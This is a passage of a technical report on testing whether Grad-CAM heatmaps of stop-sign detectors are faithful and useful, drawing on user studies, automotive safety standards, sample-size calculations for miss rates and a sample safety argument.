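For driving, an engineer could create images in which stop signs and white lines appear independently of each other, then train one detector to respond to the signs and another to respond to the lines. In images that contain both, the sign detector's heatmaps should cover the sign and the line detector's should cover the line. As with planted shortcuts, the engineer has to confirm what each detector learned before judging the heatmaps, because if the line detector also responds to signs, some heat on the sign would be correct.

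The test is limited because planted cues are usually simple. A method that finds a thick white line may still miss a detector's reliance on a faint reflection, the blur of a particular camera, or a combination of colour and position. Good results on planted cues are the closest available thing to a direct check, but they cover only the kinds of cue the testers planted.

### Stability under small changes

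If a driving scene hardly changes and the detector's output stays the same, an engineer would expect the heatmap to stay roughly the same as well. Stability is easy to measure, but the comparison has to allow for movement. If the engineer mirrors the image, the heatmap should be mirrored too. For a heatmap method $H$, an image $x$ and a change $T$, the engineer can compute the cosine similarity

$$s = \frac{T(H(x))\cdot H(T(x))}{\lVert T(H(x))\rVert\,\lVert H(T(x))\rVert},$$

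which is 1 if the two heatmaps match apart from brightness and 0 if they have no heat in common. Suppose a row of three cells has heat of 4, 1 and 0. After mirroring, a heatmap that follows the object has 0, 1 and 4, so $s$ is 1. A heatmap that ignores the change still has 4, 1 and 0, so $s$ is only 1/17, or about 0.06. Without the correction for mirroring, the heatmap that ignored the change would have looked perfectly stable.

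Stable heatmaps aren't necessarily faithful. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) measured a median stability of about 0.99 for Grad-CAM on one convolutional network, but the network's heatmaps did worse in the deletion test than those of a small vision transformer. The paper suggests that the network's heatmaps may have been "consistently unfaithful", highlighting the same irrelevant region every time. For some images, the heatmap was zero everywhere. Any small change to these images could produce an unrelated heatmap, and their stability dropped to about zero. Engineers should report these empty heatmaps separately instead of including them in the average.

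Each layer holds different features, so a heatmap can change with the choice of layer without being wrong. An engineer can run the deletion test for several layers on one set of images and settle on a layer before verification begins. A layer that worked for one network may not suit another, given how much the rankings varied in Zhang and colleagues' experiment.

Heatmap changes caused by weather or lighting are harder to interpret because these conditions can also change what the network does. Yang and colleagues darkened and tinted their images to imitate night. For every network, this moved the planned path further on average than removing the pedestrian did. If a heatmap also changed under the darker lighting, it could be accurately reflecting the network's use of other cues. The monitors described earlier depend on heatmaps changing in unfamiliar conditions, so completely stable heatmaps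 in fog or darkness would not be desirable.

A stability test should therefore record the output together with the heatmap. If light rain leaves the stop-sign score at 0.9 but moves the heat from the sign to the kerb, the engineer can paint over each in turn to check whether the detector now relies on the kerb instead of the sign. If the score falls from 0.9 to 0.3 but the heatmap looks the same, the rescaling of colours may be hiding a loss of evidence that the unscaled values will show.

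Results from testing heatmaps on one version of a network may not apply to another, because people can alter a network so that its heatmaps mislead while its accuracy stays about the same. An engineer who tests heatmaps on a development version should repeat the tests on the version that goes into the car.

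## Do heatmaps help people find a model's faults?

Even a faithful heatmap is useful only if the reader draws the right conclusion from it. Researchers test this by giving people heatmaps from models with known faults, or by asking them to pick out a model's wrong predictions. Heatmaps have helped people notice an obvious shortcut, but have helped much less with subtle faults and individual errors.

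### Quality testers and a planted shortcut

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, planted several kinds of fault in image classifiers. For one, they trained a network to tell birds from dogs using images in which every bird appeared against the sky and every dog against a bamboo forest. The network could classify the backgrounds alone with 97% accuracy, so it had learned to use them as a shortcut. Its heatmaps correctly highlighted the background.

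The researchers then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. The testers saw photographs of dogs, the model's predictions and one of three kinds of gradient heatmap, none of them Grad-CAM. They rated how likely they were to recommend the model for sale, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). For the three heatmap methods, the median ratings were 4, 4 and 3 for a sound model, and 2, 2 and 3 for a model that relied on the background. Most testers of the second model noticed that the heatmaps did not highlight what they expected, yet some still recommended it.

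Testers rejected a model trained on wrong labels more firmly, with median ratings of 1, 2 and 1, but they based this mainly on its predictions. Adebayo and colleagues suggest this may be because people already know something about dog breeds. Engineers can recognise stop signs just as easily, so they may not need a heatmap to notice a wrong label. They need more help with shortcuts, which can give correct predictions on ordinary test images. The lower ratings for the background model suggest that heatmaps help somewhat, but every group in the reported results saw heatmaps, so it is unclear how much.

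### Shortcuts the reader does not suspect

The testers could see the whole background, which was an obvious thing to suspect. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied what happens when the reader has no particular shortcut in mind. They trained classifiers on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog photographs, and added a mark (a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background) to the training images of one class. They counted a model as relying on the mark if adding it to other images switched more than 85% of them to that class, and as sound if every such percentage was below 10%.

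The heatmaps highlighted the tag or the stripes when the researchers knew about them and chose images that contained them. Even then, the heatmaps did not reliably highlight the blur.

The heatmaps also raised false alarms. The researchers scored each heatmap's similarity to an ideal one that highlighted only the tag, with 1 being a perfect match. On tagged photographs of dogs, plain gradient heatmaps scored 0.71 for the model that relied on the tag and 0.76 for the sound model, so heat on the tag would not have helped someone tell the two models apart. The researchers did not test Grad-CAM, but an engineer who sees heat on a white line should consider that the model may not rely on it.

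In the accompanying user study, 200 people rated dog classifiers on the same five-point scale. About half had trained a machine learning model before. The researchers warned one group about possible shortcuts and gave the other no warning. These were the median ratings:

| Explanation shown | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Shortcut model, no warning | Shortcut model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
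| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no method worked for people without a warning, because none led them to reject the shortcut model. The medians are slightly more favourable to heatmaps. Without a warning, people who saw heatmaps gave the shortcut model a median rating of 3 instead of 4 and still gave the sound model 4, so the heatmaps seem to have raised some doubt. But 3 is the middle of the scale, which is of little help to a company that needs a decision. A warning changed neither median for people who saw heatmaps.

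Only people who had both a warning and concept scores rejected the shortcut model. A concept score measures how strongly a model responds to something the user names in advance, such as a tag. The user has to suspect the tag first, but doesn't have to work out from a heatmap's colours whether the model is responding to it.

Engineers who know what to look for can also choose which images to examine. To confirm a shortcut, they need images that contain the suspected cue, and heatmaps for the associated class. Suppose a stop-sign detector relies on a sticker that appears in one of every 500 images. An engineer who looks at 50 heatmaps chosen at random has about a 10% chance of seeing at least one image with the sticker. If the engineer already suspects the sticker, they can collect 50 images that contain it and compare them with 50 others.

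*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion. It proposes another way to measure whether explanations can reveal an unknown shortcut, and argues that some may. Both positions can be right if a faulty model's heatmaps differ from a sound model's in ways that software can measure but people don't notice. In practice, an engineer may also have no sound model for comparison.

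### Telling correct predictions from wrong ones

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested whether explanations help people recognise a model's errors. Its 19 studies, each with 50 online participants, compared Grad-CAM with three models designed to be interpretable. Most participants knew little about machine learning. The main images showed bird species that non-experts find hard to tell apart, and the researchers hid the species names so that people had to rely on the explanations.

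In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. With Grad-CAM, they accepted 72% of the correct predictions and 67% of the wrong ones. Kim and colleagues call this confirmation bias, meaning that people who see an explanation tend to believe the prediction. The results for everyday photographs were a little better, at 71% and 55%.

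People judging predictions at those rates would be poor at filtering out errors. If a model made 100 predictions and 10 were wrong, people who judged them as the bird participants did would reject about 3 of the wrong predictions and 25 of the correct ones. Only about 12% of the rejected predictions would be wrong, compared with 10% of all predictions.

The second task reduced the bias by showing four possible predictions for the same image, each with its own heatmap. Participants had to choose the correct one, so guessing would give 25%. They succeeded 71% of the time when the model had classified the bird correctly, but only 26% when it was wrong. In 54% of the cases where the model was wrong, they could still tell which prediction it had made. The heatmaps therefore gave people some information about what the model had chosen, but almost none about whether the choice was right.

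People's confidence in a prediction also had almost no correlation with how closely the highlighted area matched the object, which is what the box tests described earlier measure. A heatmap can pass a box test without helping anyone notice a wrong prediction.

Kim and colleagues then asked participants how much more accurate a model without explanations would have to be for them to prefer it. For high-risk uses, which the study illustrated with scene understanding for automated driving, the average answer was 10.9% more accurate. Participants were willing to give up considerable accuracy for explanations that had hardly helped them recognise errors.

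*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticises HIVE for asking people to rate vague qualities on fine scales, since such ratings vary greatly from person to person. That criticism concerns models that compare images with stored examples, and it hardly applies to the four-way choice, which has a right answer. A more important limit for driving is that HIVE tested whether people could recognise wrong predictions, which even a sound detector sometimes makes. A detector that relies on poles is usually right, and HIVE does not show whether people would have noticed such a shortcut behind a correct prediction.

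### Learning a model's rule from examples

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, used a task closer to debugging. They asked 1,150 people, recruited online, to learn how a classifier behaves. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the classifier's predictions, and most also saw heatmaps. They then predicted the classifier's output for seven new images without heatmaps. The score depended on what they had learned about the classifier, so merely liking the heatmaps would not raise it.

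The researchers used three pairs of classes. One classifier told huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. Another separated two families of leaves using details that non-experts wouldn't know. The third often confused two species of fox, and half of its predictions in the experiment were wrong. Averaged over the three tests, people predicted the classifier's output correctly this often:

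| Classifier | No explanation | Grad-CAM | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Husky or wolf | 62% | 82% | 1.34 |
| Leaves | 75% | 83% | 1.10 |
| Foxes | 60% | 54% | 0.90 |

Grad-CAM was the best of six methods for the husky and wolf classifier, which is the strongest evidence here that it helps people find a shortcut. Grad-CAM's improvement for leaves was not statistically significant, although three other heatmap methods helped. No method helped with the foxes.

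The husky and wolf experiment also included heatmaps that were made without using the classifier and highlighted eye-catching parts of each image. People who saw these did slightly worse than people who saw no heatmaps, so the benefit of Grad-CAM did not come from just making people look more carefully.

Colin and colleagues think heatmaps failed for the foxes because they show where the evidence is but not what it is. If the heatmaps highlight the ears of both species, a person still doesn't know whether the classifier uses their shape, size or colour. Heatmaps were also less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike, which supports this explanation. But the experiment covered only three pairs of classes, so other differences between the pairs could also explain the result. Deletion scores, one technical test of faithfulness, did not predict which methods would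 help people.

If a traffic sign detector relies on a white line, the heatmap highlights an area outside the sign, and an engineer may notice this after a few examples. But if a network confuses 30 and 80 signs, the heatmap may highlight the first digit on both. That would show the engineer where the problem is, but not why the network misreads the digit.

### Persuasive explanations of driving

Driving studies more often measure whether people find an explanation convincing. In the human evaluation mentioned earlier, Zhang and colleagues found that people considered explanations based on whole objects more persuasive than those based on pixels. To measure this, they asked participants to rate whether each explanation had identified the right features as important. They also compared people's annotations of images that showed only the important parts with annotations of the complete images.

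*Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention* (2021) points out that boxes around whole objects, with importance scores, are easy to read, while pixel heatmaps form shapeless blobs that don't match particular objects. *CROCODILE for Enhancing Explainability of End-to-End Driving Models* argues that highlighted objects are persuasive because human recognition is based on objects.

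But both of Zhang and colleagues' measures give an explanation a higher score when it agrees with human judgement, and people should disagree with a faulty model's reasons. Suppose a car brakes because its network has mistaken a shadow for an obstacle. A faithful pixel heatmap would highlight the shadow and look wrong. An explanation that can only rank vehicles, lanes and traffic lights cannot include the shadow. It might give the top rank to a car ahead, and people would find that more persuasive.

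*AEGIS* (2025) trains driving agents to follow human patterns of attention, with the aim of making them easier to understand. In its user study, participants judged which model was more understandable and ranked three videos by how confident they felt about the driving. Neither task included a planted fault for them to find. According to *Attention Is Not Relevance* (2026), researchers who compare attention with human labels of the relevant objects have had mixed results.

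Some studies concern the people in the car. In *Explainability in Automated Driving*, Rakotonirainy, Zadeh and colleagues (2026) analysed how 37 experienced drivers, including instructors, explain what happens on the road, and they plan to test the resulting explanations on passengers. A passenger may want to know within seconds why the car is slowing down, whereas an engineer has hours to work out whether a network will fail on roads it wasn't trained on.

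Of the studies that Kuznietsov and colleagues describe, the one closest to professional use is by Mishra and colleagues. They tested an explanation interface with students and experts, and found it effective and better than text explanations. But the interface displayed a decision tree that imitated a route planner, so the result provides little evidence about heatmaps. None of the experiments described here gave perception or safety engineers the heatmaps of a driving network with a known fault.

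### Many heatmaps and follow-up tests

These experiments may understate how useful heatmaps are to engineers. HIVE's participants judged one image at a time and could not run any tests. An engineer compares hundreds of heatmaps, knows how the network was trained, and checks a suspicion by editing images or retraining, as in the debugging loop described earlier.

A repeated pattern in heatmaps can inform even beginners. Participants in a study by Colin and colleagues saw only 15 training images and still learned that the background mattered. Follow-up tests also make false alarms less harmful. For example, an engineer who wrongly suspects that a detector relies on the pole below a stop sign can paint over the pole in the image and find out within minutes that the detector doesn't need it.

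However, follow-up tests can't find a fault that nobody suspected. Suppose a detector has ten faults, and the heatmaps lead an engineer to suspect four of them and twenty harmless cues. Perfect follow-up tests would confirm the four faults and rule out the twenty cues, but the other six faults would remain undetected. More heatmaps would help only if they included images in which those faults appear and the engineer could recognise the pattern.

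Experience may also strengthen confirmation bias. An engineer who expects the detector to work may take heat on the sign as evidence that it does and dismiss heat on the pole as reasonable context. One precaution is to write down, before looking, which regions would count against the detector. Another is to mix in heatmaps from a detector with a known fault, without telling the engineer which ones.

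### An experiment with engineers

A direct test would give engineers a set of stop-sign detectors, some of them faulty, and measure whether heatmaps help them tell which. It could work as follows:

1. Train twelve detectors with similar scores on ordinary test images. Plant a different shortcut in each of six, including some away from the sign, such as poles, and some on it, such as colour. Confirm each fault with images that separate the cue from the sign.
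2. Recruit perception and safety engineers who did not build the detectors, and assign them at random to three groups. One group gets no heatmaps, one gets Grad-CAM or attention maps, and one gets uninformative heatmaps like those in Colin and colleagues' control.
3. Give every group the same images, predictions, error lists, editing tools and time. Warn half of each group about the kinds of shortcut to expect.
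4. Ask each engineer to decide whether each detector is faulty and, if so, to name the cue.

The main results would be the share of faulty detectors that engineers identify and the share of sound ones they wrongly reject. It also matters whether engineers can name the cue that a faulty detector relies on, because an engineer who rejects a detector for the wrong reason would not know how to repair it.

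The experiment would not have to be very large. If heatmaps raised the detection rate from 50% to 70%, the researchers would need about 93 judgements of faulty detectors per group to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. If each engineer judged six faulty detectors, each group would need 16 engineers. The real number would be higher, because one engineer's judgements tend to resemble each other and because comparing engineers with and without a warning divides each group in two.

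Interpreting the result requires both the share of faults found and the share of sound detectors wrongly rejected. Suppose half the detectors are faulty. Engineers with heatmaps find 70% of the faults but reject 40% of the sound detectors, while those without heatmaps find 50% and reject 10%. The heatmap group would judge 65% of the detectors correctly, compared with 70% for the other group. A development team with quick follow-up tests might still prefer the heatmaps. A team that had to accept or reject a detector on this judgement alone would have to weigh the extra faults found against four times as many false alarms.

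## Which safety claims can a heatmap support?

An engineer deciding whether to accept a stop-sign detector needs evidence for specific claims, such as how rarely it misses a sign and how well it works in fog. Heatmaps can help support claims about what the detector relies on. But most of the stop-sign requirements call for counts of missed signs and false alarms or measurements of position, which heatmaps can't replace.

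### Faults, insufficiencies and the assurance argument

ISO 26262, the main functional safety standard for road vehicles, covers hazards caused by malfunctions, such as a faulty memory chip that corrupts a detector's weights. But the detector can also miss a half-hidden sign when every part works as designed. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for a pedestrian detector that triggers emergency braking, points out that a system can meet the standard and still be hazardous because it perceives its surroundings poorly.

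ISO 26262 also rates components by how dangerous their malfunctions would be. The lowest rating, QM, means that ordinary quality management is enough. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) uses case studies to argue that poor perception in components with this rating can still have critical safety consequences.

ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a fault and calls their causes functional insufficiencies. *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks* (2022) gives the example of an object detector that misclassifies objects. It also describes how the standard divides situations into known safe, known unsafe, unknown unsafe and unknown safe. According to *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022), ISO 21448 requires a quantitative acceptance criterion for each safety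 goal, and engineers can divide that criterion among subsystems such as perception. For stop signs, the criterion could be the number of missed signs per 1,000 miles.

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), extends both standards to AI. It explains that AI has too many uses and changes too quickly for detailed requirements, so it concentrates on the principles behind an assurance argument that each project writes for itself. Priyadershi and colleagues note that an annex lists explainability as a safety-related property, but that safety standards describe outcomes without prescribing methods. ISO lists the document as due for revision, so its guidance may change.

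AMLAS is guidance, not a standard, and covers six stages from defining the scope to deployment. Each stage ends with an argument that sets out the evidence and its assumptions. Hawkins and colleagues ask developers to translate each vehicle requirement into something they can test on the network. For example, the requirement to identify pedestrians in their correct position becomes a limit on the size of the boxes the network draws. No box may be more than 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that contains the whole pedestrian. Engineers check this by measuring the boxes and don't need a heatmap to do it.

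Hawkins, in BSI's worked example, sets out what verification under ISO/PAS 8800 has to provide:

- evidence that the AI system conforms to its safety requirements;
- evidence that gives confidence in the absence of unintended functionality;
- pass/fail criteria for every test case.

Heatmaps are most relevant to unintended functionality, because they can reveal shortcuts, such as the white line, that conformity tests may miss.

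### ISO 21448 on interpretability

*The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI* reports that ISO 21448 recommends analysing whether machine learning software can be interpreted, to show that its decisions rest on relevant data and not on artefacts. For the stop-sign detector, the sign is relevant and the white line is an artefact. The paper adds that such an analysis can serve as a pass/fail criterion in validation or verification.

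This recommendation is probably not binding. ISO/PAS 8800 refers to Annex D.2 for ISO 21448's AI safety concepts, and the contents list of ISO (2022) marks Annex D as informative, meaning that it gives guidance rather than requirements.

The contents list of the August 2024 draft of ISO/PAS 8800 instead puts "Attention or saliency maps" under training safety measures, in an informative annex that also covers transfer learning and data augmentation. Verification has its own clause, and none of its headings mentions heatmaps. The two documents are compatible, because engineers may use a heatmap test in verification but don't have to. If they do, they have to show that the test works. Two certification experts interviewed by Fresz and colleagues warned that certifiers check whether evidence fits a standard, but have no process for checking that the evidence is correct. An unfaithful heatmap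 could therefore pass certification without anyone intending to deceive.

### UN and EU vehicle rules

Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems on 24 June 2026. Autonomous Vehicle International wrote at the time that they would enter into force in around a month. The summary of the proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists a safety management system, testing in simulation, on tracks and on roads, a safety case, and monitoring after deployment, but no heatmaps or other explanations of a network's outputs. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a co-chair of the group that drafted the rules said in March that the drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. This seems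 to let manufacturers choose whether to include heatmaps in a safety case.

Regulation 2022/1426 contains the EU's main rules on automated driving systems. The French project PRISSMA, which lists this regulation among its sources, aims for evaluations of AI to cover interpretability. That aim is the project's own and does not show that EU law requires heatmaps.

In *2.8 Explainability*, guidance that predates the UN rules, Omeiza and Kunze found that regulations on explaining automated decisions were too general and set no specific requirements for driving. They quote a recommendation from Britain's National Physical Laboratory that investigators should be able to use stored data to question a driving system's decisions after an incident. To produce heatmaps for such an investigation, engineers would need the original camera frames and the exact version of the network that was driving.

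### How many signs a failure rate needs

SR1 requires correct detection in 95% of frames within 80 metres, but this requirement comes from a limit on how many signs, rather than frames, the vehicle may miss. Suppose the vehicle encounters 200 stop signs per 1,000 miles, and the safety analysts accept one missed sign per 5,000 miles. The detector may then miss no more than 1 sign in 1,000. The engineer also has to define a miss, for example as too few detections for the vehicle to stop in time.

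If the detector misses each sign with probability $p$, its chance of finding $n$ independent signs without a miss is $(1-p)^n$. To show with 95% confidence that $p$ is below 0.001, the engineer needs enough signs to make this chance at most 5% when $p = 0.001$:

$$0.999^n \le 0.05, \qquad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.999} \approx 2{,}995.$$

The test therefore takes about 3,000 signs without a single miss. A good detector may still fail it. One that misses 1 sign in 2,000, half the permitted rate, would get through only 22% of the time. Allowing some misses makes the test fairer to good detectors but requires more signs:

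| Misses allowed | Signs needed | Chance that a detector with half the permitted rate passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 3,000 | 22% |
| 1 | about 4,740 | 31% |
| 2 | about 6,290 | 39% |
| 5 | about 10,510 | 57% |

The engineer must choose the row before testing, because starting with 3,000 signs and adding more whenever the detector misses one gives a bad detector extra chances to pass.

The image collection in Hawkins's example averages about 1,200 images per class, too few to supply 3,000 different stop signs even if every image showed a different one.

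Video provides many more frames, but frames of the same sign are far from independent. If $\rho$ is the correlation between misses in any two frames of one sign, then $m$ frames are worth about

$$\frac{m}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones for estimating the share of frames with a detection. An approach to a sign gives about 170 frames. With a correlation of 0.5, they are worth only two independent frames. For the rate of missed signs, the whole approach counts as one trial.

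The requirement on the detector can be looser if other components compensate for some of its misses. Hawkins and colleagues advise accounting for such redundancy when setting requirements for a learned component. Suppose the vehicle also has a digital map that contains 90% of the signs the detector misses. The detector could then miss 1 sign in 100 while the vehicle missed only 1 in 1,000, and the test would need about 300 signs instead of 3,000. The engineer has to measure the 90% on signs the detector misses, because the map and the detector can fail on the same signs. For example, a temporary stop sign at roadworks may be missing from the map and look unlike the signs in the training images.

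Heatmaps can't reduce the number of signs in the same way. To justify a shorter test, the engineer would need measurements from many detectors showing how the miss rate depends on where the heat lies. Without those measurements, 3,000 heatmaps centred on signs can't replace any of the trials.

### False alarms and position

SR2 concerns images with no stop sign on the vehicle's path. If it permits a false report in up to 1% of frames, a camera running at 30 frames a second could lead to about one every three seconds. The object-tracking software would have to filter out isolated false reports, so false reports that persist over many frames are more dangerous.

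The engineer needs 299 independent, representative scenes, with one frame from each and no false report in any, to show at 95% confidence that the rate of false reports is below 1%. A separate set of difficult scenes should include the objects that Hawkins names as likely causes of confusion, such as trees and advertising boards. If the detector reports a stop sign on a red advertisement, that counts as a failure regardless of the heatmap. The heatmap may show that the red area raised the score, and the engineer can then test more red advertisements.

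SR3 requires the reported position of a sign to lie within 1.2 metres of the true one. To check this, the engineer has to survey the signs' real positions and compare them with the system's output. With the camera used in earlier examples, a heatmap cell 32 pixels wide covers 2.6 metres at a distance of 80 metres, more than twice the permitted error. The heatmap also gives no distance along the road. It may help a developer find out why a box is misplaced, but it can't show that the detector meets SR3.

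### What the haze result covers

MLR2 extends the required precision to rain, fog, glare and other conditions. In Hawkins's example, the engineers wanted to show that the detector could spot stop signs in fog at least as well as a competent human driver. They used DeepCert, which combines testing with formal verification (mathematical proof about a network's output over a range of inputs). The selected model met the precision requirement up to a haze level of 0.5.

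To use this result, an engineer has to relate the haze level to real fog. Suppose a level of 0.5 means that half of each pixel's value comes from grey haze and half from the scene. In real fog, the grey share grows with distance. If $V$ is the visibility, defined as the distance at which 5% of the light still gets through, the grey share at distance $d$ is

$$h = 1 - 0.05^{\,d/V}.$$

For a sign 80 metres away, a share of 0.5 corresponds to a visibility of about 350 metres. If visibility falls to 100 metres, the share at 80 metres is 0.91, far above the level at which the model met the requirement. The share then falls to 0.5 only when the sign is 23 metres away, a distance a car at 50 km/h covers in 1.7 seconds. On this interpretation, the haze result supports SR1's full distance only in fairly light fog.

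If the highlighted area of a heatmap moves from the sign to the road markings as the haze thickens, the detector may be relying partly on the markings to pass the fog test. The engineer should then test foggy scenes without the markings. But only the test results can show whether precision stays above 0.9.

Nobody can test every combination of conditions to the same standard. Testing 3,000 signs for each of the 1,728 combinations in MLR2 would take more than five million signs. Hawkins's engineers instead added images at the extremes of each range, and combinations that experts considered difficult, such as fog with partly hidden signs in low light. This approach assumes that the detector behaves similarly between the tested conditions. One expert interviewed by Fresz and colleagues doubted that engineers can easily find groups of inputs that a neural network treats alike. Heatmaps can give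 a reason to doubt a particular group. If the heat lies on the sign in light rain but on the kerb in medium rain, the engineer should test the two conditions separately.

### Shortcuts, data and further tests

A heatmap is useful, in the terms of ISO 21448, when it helps move a situation from unknown unsafe to known unsafe. Borg and colleagues proposed their automated test for this purpose, to flag models that respond to irrelevant pixels. Before the engineer looks at heatmaps, signs without a white line may be one of many untested variations. Heat on the line gives the engineer a reason to test them.

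Heatmaps can also cast doubt on an assumption about the data. According to the University of York's guidance page *interpretability requirements*, interpreting a model may reveal gaps or weaknesses in its data. Using German images for a British detector, as Hawkins's developers did, assumes that the shared signs look alike in both countries and that their surroundings don't matter. But Germans drive on the right and usually place signs on that side of the road. If heatmaps for British images show that the score depends on the kerb or on the side of the road, the assumption about surroundings should be re-examined.

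Artificial images carry a similar risk. The developers used generative AI to add rain and glare to images, and checked random samples for relevance and accuracy. People might overlook a faint texture that the software leaves around signs, but the network could learn to use it. If a heatmap is bright on an empty patch of wet road, the engineer could compare the artificial rain with real rain.

Testing whether a heatmap falls inside a sign's bounding box can hide evidence that the heatmap is centred on something else. Hawkins's labelling rule requires each box to contain the entire sign, even if something covers part of it. If leaves hide half a sign, they fill about half the box, and a heatmap centred on them would count as being on the sign. The engineer should therefore use the outline of the visible part instead of the box.

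Heatmaps can also show where more trials would be most useful. Suppose a detector misses none of the signs in a random sample of 3,000, of which 150 have no pole. With 95% confidence, the overall miss rate is below 1 in 1,000, but the rate for signs without poles is only known to be below about 1 in 50. If the heatmaps often highlight poles, the engineer has a reason to collect many more signs without poles before looking at another small group.

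### Why one bad heatmap can matter more than many good ones

Suppose an engineer samples 300 signs that the detector found, and every heatmap is centred on the sign. If $r$ is the true share of heatmaps that lie off the sign, the upper limit at 95% confidence is

$$r < 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.0099.$$

Off-sign heatmaps therefore probably occur for fewer than 1% of detected signs of the kind sampled. This result does not show how many signs the detector misses, because all 300 heatmaps come from signs it found. A detector that misses 50 of 1,000 signs could easily produce the same result, as could one that misses none.

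The result is also weaker as evidence about shortcuts. Suppose the heatmap is off-sign in a share $s$ of the detections that depend on a shortcut. With no off-sign heatmaps among 300, the share of all detections that depend on one is below about $0.0099/s$. This limit is 1.2% if $s$ is 0.8, and 5% if $s$ is 0.2. A larger sample would lower the 0.0099 but wouldn't change $s$. For a shortcut on the sign itself, such as its red colour, $s$ is zero in an off-sign test, so no number of good heatmaps would set a limit.

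One bad heatmap can justify an investigation because investigating takes little effort. In the earlier example of a box test, about 30% of the detections that failed did depend on the white line. Painting over the line takes minutes, so the engineer should check even though the suspicion will usually be wrong. If the detector then misses the sign, and also misses real signs that have no line, the engineer has found a fault. Hawkins and colleagues expect a team to use verification findings to revisit earlier stages, such as training, the data or even the requirements.

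The bad heatmap is not enough to reject the detector, because the heatmap may misrepresent what the detector relies on. If the detector still finds signs after the line is removed, the engineer can keep it under consideration and record both results. Accepting a detector takes much stronger evidence, because the safety claim covers all the intended roads and conditions, including those for which nobody has looked at a heatmap.

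### A sample argument

The following fragment uses heatmaps as supporting evidence for a claim about shortcuts. The numbers are invented. In all the tests, the signs are independent and come from the verification data.

| Part of the argument | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim 1 | On the intended roads, the detector misses fewer than 1 stop sign in 1,000. |
| Evidence for claim 1 | The detector found all of 3,000 signs, sampled at random from those roads. |
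| Claim 2 | The detector does not depend on things around the sign that may be absent. |
| Main evidence for claim 2 | The detector found all of 300 signs without poles and all of 300 signs without white lines. |
| Supporting evidence for claim 2 | For 300 detected signs, chosen at random, every heatmap had at least half its heat on the visible part of the sign. |

Claim 1 assumes that the limit of 1 in 1,000 is correct. Under AMLAS, the argument for the learned component explicitly assumes that the safety requirements assigned to the component are correct, and the safety case for the whole vehicle has to justify those requirements.

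The heatmap evidence for claim 2 needs further assumptions:

- The heatmap method reveals at least 80% of detections that depend on roadside shortcuts. The engineer has measured this by planting such shortcuts in detectors of the same design.
- The engineer chose the layer, score and pass threshold before seeing the 300 heatmaps.
- The signs are close enough for the sign and its surroundings to occupy different cells of the heatmap. The evidence therefore doesn't cover distant signs.
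- The developers did not train the detector to produce heatmaps centred on signs.
- The heatmaps come from the version of the network that will run in the car, including any compression applied to make it faster.

Each assumption needs its own support. The example argument in the August 2024 draft of ISO/PAS 8800 includes "assurance claim points", which mark where the writer gives reasons to trust an assumption, a piece of evidence or the reasoning that connects them. The results with planted shortcuts would belong at the point attached to the heatmap evidence.

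An engineer can check how much the argument depends on the heatmaps by removing them. Claim 1 is unaffected. Claim 2 then covers only poles and white lines, because these are the only cues that the main evidence tests directly. The heatmaps give limited support for the wider version of claim 2, because they might have revealed that the detector depended on a kerb or a fence that nobody had thought to test. If the engineer instead removes the tests on signs without poles and lines, the heatmaps can't support claim 2 alone, because they don't show whether the detector would find a sign when those cues are missing.

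If a heatmap fails the threshold, the engineer tests the detector on new signs that lack the highlighted cue. If the detector finds them as reliably as before, the engineer includes both the failed heatmap and the follow-up results in the safety argument. Otherwise, the engineer sends the detector back to its developers. The repaired detector is a new network, so it needs fresh verification images and a new count of 3,000 signs.

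## How do heatmaps compare with other explanation methods as safety evidence?

In the sample argument for the stop-sign detector, heatmaps only added support to a claim that rested on other tests. Other explanation methods produce edited images, written reasons or diagrams of causes, and some of these may suit a safety argument better than heatmaps. Priyadershi and colleagues scored six explanation methods against safety standards, and Grad-CAM ranked last.

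### A rubric for types of output

Priyadershi and colleagues used AMLAS, ISO 21448, ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 26262 to draw up 19 criteria for the evidence an explanation should provide. The criteria cover seven stages: hazard identification, safety requirements, data management, model development, verification, monitoring on the road, and incident investigation. For each criterion, they asked whether a method's type of output could ever meet it, however well someone applied the method. They scored the answer as "satisfies" (2 points), "partial" (1) or "fails" (0).

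One criterion is that an explanation must show a directed path of causes from an input condition to hazardous behaviour. A structural causal model meets this criterion by definition, because it is a diagram of variables joined by arrows, with an equation for how each variable depends on its direct causes. For the stop-sign detector, the arrows might run from fog to low contrast, then to a low stop-sign score, and then to a failure to brake. SHAP does not meet the criterion because it produces a ranked list of features with no causal links between them.

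| Method | Satisfies | Partial | Fails | Points out of 38 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structural causal model | 16 | 3 | 0 | 35 |
| Causal tracing | 9 | 7 | 3 | 25 |
| Counterfactual explanation (a changed input) | 5 | 7 | 7 | 17 |
| Written reasoning trace | 3 | 9 | 7 | 15 |
| SHAP | 4 | 6 | 9 | 14 |
| Grad-CAM | 2 | 3 | 14 | 7 |

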